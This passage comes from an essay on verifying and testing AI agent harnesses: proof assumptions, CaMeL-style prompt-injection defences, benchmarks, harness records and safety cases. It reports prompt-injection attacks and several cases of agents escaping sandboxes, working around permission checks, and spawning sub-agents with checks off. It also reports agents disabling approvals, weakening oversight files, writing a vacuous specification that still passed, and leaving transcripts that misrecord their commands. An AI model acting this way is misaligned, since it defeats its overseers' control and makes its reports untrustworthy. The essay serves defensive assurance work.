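The supervisor's guarantee covers the net. Gu and Zhu list four assumptions under which it also holds for the running system. The last column applies each assumption to Ana's agent.

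| Assumption | What it requires | A failure for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The starting marks describe the real starting state | The net starts with an approval she never gave |
| A2, step simulation | Each permitted call or outside event changes the system as the net predicts | The interface records a deletion in Documents as one in the scratch folder |
| A3, safety reflection | Any real state that matches a permitted state of the net is safe | Nobody listed overwriting a file as forbidden |
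| A4, complete mediation | Every consequential action passes the gate, and every relevant outside event reaches the net | She withdraws an approval, but the gate never receives the message |

The transfer theorem is that if A1 to A4 hold and the supervisor is safe on the net, every state the running system reaches is safe. The proof is again by induction. The net and the system start in matching states (A1). Each later step is a permitted call, a reported event, or something internal such as reasoning (A4), and the two still match after it (A2). The supervisor keeps the net out of forbidden states, so the real system is safe too (A3).

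Gu and Zhu describe a failure for each of the theorem's four assumptions to show that it needs them all. They consider the interface, which A2 depends on, the part most prone to error in practice. The deletions caused by shells and links support this view.

Two ordinary security measures support the part of A4 about actions. A sandbox stops the agent's process from changing files or using the network except through the gate. For actions on another company's server, Gu and Zhu suggest a credential broker, a trusted program that holds the passwords and keys the tools need. If the agent reached the server some other way, it would lack the credentials to log in.

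Neither measure has a proof here. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

A sandbox can't ensure that reports of outside events arrive. Tool results already come back through the gate, and the harness can accept Ana's decisions only through a channel that confirms they are hers. For any other event, either the source has to report it or the gate has to check for it. For example, the gate could check whether a freeze is in force before allowing a release.

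Complete mediation may also require several checks for one task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that reads company records, may send them to an outside service for processing, passes a draft to another agent for review, and emails the result to someone outside the company. Permission to read a record doesn't include permission to send it anywhere, so each step needs its own authorisation. The user can also withdraw approval while the email is waiting in a queue, so the harness has to check again just before sending it, as it does for a file that changes after a check.

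### Checking the surroundings

A proof about the harness can treat the model as arbitrary, but it still needs a description of what the disk, the tools and other people's programs do.

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks such a description while the system runs. They designed it for machines such as cars and robots. Engineers can prove that the controller of such a machine is safe in a mathematical model of how things move, and ModelPlex turns that model into a test of whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next. If a change fails the test, the proof may no longer apply, and the machine switches to a fail-safe action such as braking. ModelPlex can also test a controller's decision before the machine acts on it.

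Ana's harness could do something similar. If the model of her disk predicts that a call will remove exactly one file, the harness could check the disk after the call and stop the agent if anything else had changed. This would prevent further damage but not undo the first mistake, and in the case of the 48,218 files, a single call did all the damage.

Gu and Zhu's gate has a simpler check of this kind. If the gate observes an event that the net doesn't allow at that point, it stops admitting calls and alerts a person, but events it doesn't observe can't trigger the check.

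A description of the surroundings can also be too narrow from the start. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, examine Anthropic's proofs that open-source libraries do not crash. Each proof is about a short driver program, written for fuzzing, that makes one fixed series of calls to the library. (These drivers are also called harnesses, but they have nothing to do with agents.)

Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the library checks the request against the full 64, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The driver reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

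Their solution is a driver that can make any legal sequence of calls. They write the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example,

$$\neg\,\text{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{open}$$

means that no read happens until something has opened the data. An AI system wrote drivers for 29 libraries and people reviewed them. On average the new drivers use 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the old ones.

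Nobody has yet proved the libraries safe under the new drivers. That will be harder, because each proof needs a fact that stays true after any number of calls, such as "the current position is never past the end of the data". A proof about Ana's delete tool would need a similar fact, because a proof that covered only one deletion from a fresh start would not apply once an earlier command had changed the current folder.

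### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects an agent against prompt injection by controlling which information can influence its actions. An injection could occur if Ana asks her agent to add up her invoices and email the total to her accountant, and one invoice contains an instruction to send the total to someone else.

As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives Ana's request but never the invoices, and writes a short program to read them, extract the total and email it to the accountant. A quarantined model reads the invoices but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the developer's policies before each tool call. A policy might allow data from Ana's files to go only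 to people she has authorised to read it.

The invoice can still make the total wrong or affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. CaMeL partly answers Li and Zhao's point that a tool call doesn't show where the instruction came from, because its interpreter keeps that information outside the model's output. But CaMeL still relies on the privileged model to write a sensible program, so separating the data doesn't help if that model makes a mistake about the home directory, as GPT-5.6 did.

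The original CaMeL was for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can violate its guarantee even if each one runs CaMeL correctly. Their version, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data separate when one agent passes work to another. On a benchmark with planted attacks, averaged across five models, the attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero per cent with multi-CaMeL.

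Another successor, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), has a stronger proof. It defines a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label for its source, and proves a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in untrusted data, each trusted result has the same probability in both, although the untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes. A developer can mark untrusted data as trusted, but only with an explicit command that reviewers can find.

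Lean checked the proofs, which cover the interpreter that calls the model, so this harness has less unverified code between the theorem and the running agent. An agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on a banking benchmark. Such failures can occur despite the proofs because a theorem about information flow need not exclude everything that a benchmark counts as a successful attack.

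### Is this only a new place to stop?

One objection is that these proofs have the same weakness as seL4's assumption about direct memory access. An agent's harness can be correct even when effects occur outside the modelled interface or a tool behaves differently from how it was modelled.

Moon and Varshney reply that the remaining question is about ordinary software. Engineers can inspect, test and fix it, whereas nobody can yet prove from a model's weights that it will never output the wrong request. They tested the compiled PocketFlow loop without a model, using a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. That is good evidence about the loop, but it doesn't show that the tools did only what the recorded events describe.

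They also argue that the remaining assumption does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but less clearly so of effect exclusivity, because a stronger model might find a route that the developers forgot to close, even if a weaker one never does.

The reply also depends on a narrow interface, such as PocketFlow's four kinds of action, which are few enough to examine one by one. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if one of the actions is a general shell, the guarantee is only as good as the limits on that shell. Coding agents usually have a general shell, so most of their protection would come from the sandbox, which neither proof covers.

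### Permitted but unwise

Both proofs concern rules that someone has written down precisely, such as "delete only inside the scratch folder" rather than "delete only what Ana won't miss." A harness that enforces the first rule will let the agent delete Ana's thesis drafts if they are in the scratch folder.

Approvals have the same limit. Gu and Zhu say their gate does not protect against a person approving something harmful, or against a permitted call with harmful contents that the validator accepts. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception, which depend on what the model's words mean. In tests with planted attacks, *Bounded Agents* (2026) records 14 cases in which the attacker's action was the same type as the user's own task, so a rule about types of action can't distinguish between them.

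Evidence about the model therefore still matters for choices the harness permits. The harness can limit the damage from a bad choice, but someone has to find out how often the model makes one.

Even a written rule may restrict nothing. Moon and Varshney used AI to write specifications from a template that included a list of tool calls and a rule that every call on the list be permitted. One test agent had no such calls, and its important action was reading documents from an approved set. When the AI had access to the agent's code, it left the list empty. The rule was then true because there were no calls to check, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. The specification still passed all three of the project's quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

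Without access to the code, the AI used the tool-call list to represent the documents, which gave the rule some content. A reader who checked only whether the proof succeeded could not have told the two versions apart.

### What the limits cost

Checking each action takes little time. The system in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) checks and records every action an agent submits, and its median delay was under 1.3 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks.

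Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 industrial tasks that required several agents to cooperate. Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned a result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

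These losses occurred with no security policies switched on. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking benchmark. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, does about as well as CaMeL does with its checks off, so a stronger guarantee doesn't always make an agent less useful.

Whether CaMeL is worth using depends partly on the model. In the attack tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 without CaMeL followed 1.5 per cent of the planted instructions and GPT-5.5 followed none, so CaMeL had little to prevent. But they warn that attacks adapted to a particular model succeed more often than a fixed set, and other research has found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

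Gu and Zhu measured a different drawback: how often the gate refuses legitimate requests. They used a simple script in place of a language model. The script sometimes acted too early, even without an attack, and about 15 per cent of runs without the gate ended in an unapproved release. With the gate, none did and every task still finished, but the gate refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per run. The script always carried on after a refusal, while a real model might give up.

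A stricter gate can refuse fewer requests. Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or through an intermediate state, and it tries the second route half the time. From the intermediate state, it requests a forbidden action 99 per cent of the time. If its probabilities stay the same after each refusal, a gate that permits the second route will on average refuse it 49.5 times per task, while a gate that blocks that route at the start will on average refuse it once.

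This depends on knowing the agent's habits. In another of Gu and Zhu's examples, a wrong estimate of those habits produced a stricter gate, and the agent needed 100 calls on average instead of two. The mistake made the agent slower but not less safe, because the stricter gate only removes permissions from another gate that is already safe.

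## Testing and documenting the whole agent

Few developers will ever prove anything about their harness. They can still test the complete agent and claim safety only for what they tested. Bisconti and colleagues write the object of such a claim as

$$S = (M, H, E),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, and $E$ the environment, meaning the files, websites or databases that the agent acts on. On this view, a model that can only read Ana's files and the same model with a shell are two different systems, and each needs its own evidence.

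### A test that scores files instead of replies

Their benchmark puts a model in a simulated office where it can list folders, read files and write files. The 157 scenarios run for up to 20 turns each. A simulated employee starts with harmless requests and later makes a dangerous one. In one scenario, a file requires a person to approve every release of a company's AI model. The employee asks for a summary of the file and then a small legitimate edit, complains about a deadline, and finally asks the agent to remove the approval step.

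The harness copies the files before and after each turn. The agent fails only if a file ends up in an unsafe state the designers specified beforehand, whatever the model wrote in its reply.

Across nine models, this happened in 44.4 per cent of 1,403 scored runs. The rate ranged from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Roughly another 20 per cent of runs were too unclear to classify and count as passes, so the true failure rate could be as high as 64 per cent.

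The average was 93.3 per cent in the "loss of control" scenarios, where the agent weakens human oversight. Every model's rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests there were only about ten such scenarios. Bisconti and colleagues concede that these requests resemble ordinary office edits, so the high rate may partly reflect how they wrote the scenarios. In a real office, the employee might also have the authority to change the file. Still, the result points to a risk in keeping Ana's rule in a settings file that the agent can edit, because only the model's judgement protects it there.

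An agent that never changed a file would pass every scenario, so the benchmark has a second measure, the Safe Agency Score:

$$\text{SAS} = b \cdot \max(c - u,\; 0).$$

Here $b$ is the share of harmless requests that the agent completes correctly, $c$ is how often it changes a file when a harmless request calls for the change, and $u$ is how often it makes the unsafe change. For GPT-5.3 Codex, $c - u$ is 91.9 minus 23.1, or 68.8 per cent. It completed nearly all the harmless requests correctly, so its score is only slightly lower, at 68.5 per cent.

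Bisconti and colleagues then ran some of the models in other harnesses.

| Model | Harness | Unsafe outcomes | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Benchmark's own | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Benchmark's own | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Benchmark's own | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 69.8% |

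GPT-5.3 edited hardly any files in the Codex harness, even for harmless requests, and that is the only reason it looks six times safer there. Haiku's increase in Claude Code amounts to about six scenarios and could easily be chance, because each scenario ran only once.

### Recording which agent was tested

A test result is of little use if nobody can tell later which agent produced it. Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components and propose a standard record with an entry for each. For Ana's agent, the tools entry would include the delete tool and the version of its definition. The memory entry would give the compaction rule, and the sandboxing entry would list the folders that the agent's processes can reach.

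The record must also name the model version, because the model and harness affect each other's behaviour. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 per cent in one harness and 12 per cent in another. Safety results can differ even more. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other systems. OpenAI later reported that using its production harness and system prompt instead of its research set-up could cut the models' measured tendency to do this more than 100-fold. This result is preliminary and comes from one evaluation, so it doesn't show how much safer production harnesses are in general.

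A harness can also change while it runs, for example if the agent edits its own settings. Gertler and colleagues therefore want five records: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration when a run starts, any material changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Claude Code doesn't automatically produce any of the last three records, although its logs can be used to partly reconstruct the changes made during a run.

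An agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to edit the record of it too. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally turns off the approval for that tool. Someone reviewing one change at a time might accept all three. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the record where the agent can't write to it and comparing it with separate observations of the configuration. Even a protected log can contain false entries. An independent investigation of the July incident found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands that differed from the ones that ran.

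### Which tests to repeat after a change

A developer can use a record of what changed to work out which of the six premises are in doubt. The table shows this for Ana's agent.

| Change | Premises in doubt | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool that moves files | Coverage, translation, mediation, accumulation | Model tests with the new tool in the prompt; wrapper tests; tasks that combine moving and deleting |
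| A different compaction rule | Memory, coverage | Long tasks in which Ana's rule must survive several compactions |
| Another shell | Translation, coverage | Commands with spaces, quotation marks and special characters; a sample of the model's own commands |
| A looser sandbox | Mediation | Attempts to reach protected files through every tool |
| A new model version | Identity, coverage, memory | Every test in which the model chooses the output or writes the summary |

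Changing the shell can affect more than translation, because the harness usually tells the model which shell it has. The model then writes different commands, so tests of the old commands no longer cover what it will do. A new compaction rule doesn't affect how the delete tool treats links, so the developer can keep the results of earlier tests of that behavior.

Tools can also change without the harness developer doing anything. Gertler and colleagues mention the "rug pull", an attack in which a tool changes after someone has approved it but remains trusted. The harness should therefore compare each tool with the version that passed the tests.

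### What safety cases say about the harness

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases to tie evidence to a particular system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), is a template for arguing that a model can't add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. Its users break this risk into specific threats, such as an amateur using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. They then choose test tasks that stand in for each threat and show that the model does too badly on them to pose an unacceptable risk. Each step has a side-claim that needs support,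 such as that the tasks resemble real attacks. It may also have "defeaters", or reasons the step could fail.

Goemans and colleagues use the harness to bring out everything the model can do. They want testers to add tools and scaffolds until further effort stops helping. This works for showing that a model can't do something, because a model that fails with the best available harness will probably fail with a worse one. But Ana's agent can delete her files, and she needs to know that it won't. A good result in the best harness is weak evidence that the agent will behave well in a worse one, which might lose her rule or mishandle a path.

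It can be unclear which system a published safety case covers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, so the omission may have mattered less than in a case for a product. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to define the system, list the prompts, scaffolds and tools they used in testing, and say which changes would invalidate the case.

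*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example with a clearer boundary. A company called RobotCorp uses a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Its safety case covers the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, and classes the agent supplied by Google as part of the environment. The case relies on this environment but gives no assurance about it.

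### What a system card says about the harness

Developers more often publish system cards, reports of the tests they ran before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the set-up of its agent tests in some detail. In the test of malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 had Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in deployment. It refused 90.3 per cent of the requests.

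Another test ran Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product with an attacker's instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded 2.64 per cent of the time with the extra safeguards off and never with them on. Cowork always runs some of those safeguards, so the 2.64 per cent rate comes from a configuration that no customer has.

In a third test, which hid instructions in coding tasks, a safety classifier sent 95 per cent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 per cent of the requests that Opus handled and on none of the 369 that Fable handled. This is weak evidence that Fable resists such attacks better, because the classifier determined which requests each model received. But without the breakdown by model, readers would have attributed Opus's failures to Fable. Outside testers have to check for such switches themselves. According to *Claude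 Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded them in a separate log event.

The card also corrects an earlier mistake. Gray Swan, the company that ran some of the tests, had labelled certain runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first. The model had actually been reasoning, because Anthropic had changed a default setting. Recording the configuration at the start of each run would probably have exposed the error.

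These figures don't give a rate for a harness that a customer builds. In the card's section on mental health, Anthropic encourages such customers to add safeguards comparable to its own, but they have to measure the result themselves.

### An assumption list for Ana's agent

The seL4 developers publish what their proof assumes. A harness developer could likewise publish what its tests assume. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that an assurance argument have a version number and state its assumptions, who owns them, and what would invalidate them. For Ana's agent, the list might look like this.

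| Assumption | Who is responsible | Evidence | How a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that passed the tests writes every reply | Model provider | Tests of the version that customers get | The model name in a reply is not the expected one |
| Every prompt contains Ana's rule word for word | Harness developer | Long tasks with several compactions | A text comparison before each model call fails |
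| The delete tool removes only what the call names, and only in the scratch folder | Tool developer | Made-up calls with links, spaces and unfinished paths | Another file is missing after the call |
| No other tool can change Ana's other files | Harness developer, or Ana if she loosens the settings | Attempts to write outside the folder through every tool | A separate log of disk changes contains an unexpected entry |
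| Reports to the model are true | Tool developer | Tests with a full disk, a timeout and a cancelled command | A separate check of the disk disagrees with the report |
| A stop request ends everything the agent started | Harness developer | Tests that leave a script running | A process is still running afterwards |
| Ana can afford to lose everything in the scratch folder | Ana | She confirms this before the task | She misses a file |

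Some of these checks are weaker than others. The model's name in a reply doesn't show whether the provider has compressed the model or changed its sampling code. The last assumption has no automatic check. The list may also be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues ask for an argument that a list of hazards is complete, but a convincing one is hard to imagine for an agent with a shell.

### Too many configurations

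Ana's agent may not stay the same long enough to test. If each of the eight components had just three settings, there would be $3^8 = 6{,}561$ different harnesses for every model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, but an agent's prompts, tools and model can change faster than people can update the argument by hand. The owner may not control these changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.

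Small changes can cause serious damage. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty configuration update to a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

A developer can reply that most of the 6,561 combinations don't need separate tests. If each component must meet a fixed requirement, such as "the delete tool never removes anything outside the folder", the developer only needs to test each component's settings against its requirement, which takes $8 \times 3 = 24$ sets of tests.

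This reply is well supported for ordinary code. PK found most of the known bugs around three verified systems by testing only their interfaces, and Moon and Varshney tested their harness's loop without a model. The same approach suits Ana's delete tool because testers can easily check whether each call removed the right file.

The reply is only an analogy when applied to the parts of the harness that change what the model reads. A compaction rule can meet every requirement its developer wrote down and still produce a prompt that the model handles badly. Gringras found something similar when map-reduce dropped the answer options from the questions it sent to its workers. In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, the rate of unsafe outcomes hardly changed between harnesses for Gemini and GLM but fell sharply for GPT-5.3, and nobody could have known which would happen without running the whole agent.

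Components can also interact. Testing every pair of settings from different components would mean covering $28 \times 9 = 252$ combinations, and would still miss faults that occur only when three settings combine.

A model may also look for a way around a check, which the network in a distributed system doesn't do. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it started sub-agents with the checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. At that rate, a test of 1,000 outputs would find no such cases at least nine times in ten. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it.

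A developer could run the interface tests after every change, since they use few resources, and test the whole agent only after changes that affect the model's input. For a coding agent whose prompts, tools and model all change often, most changes may require testing the whole agent.
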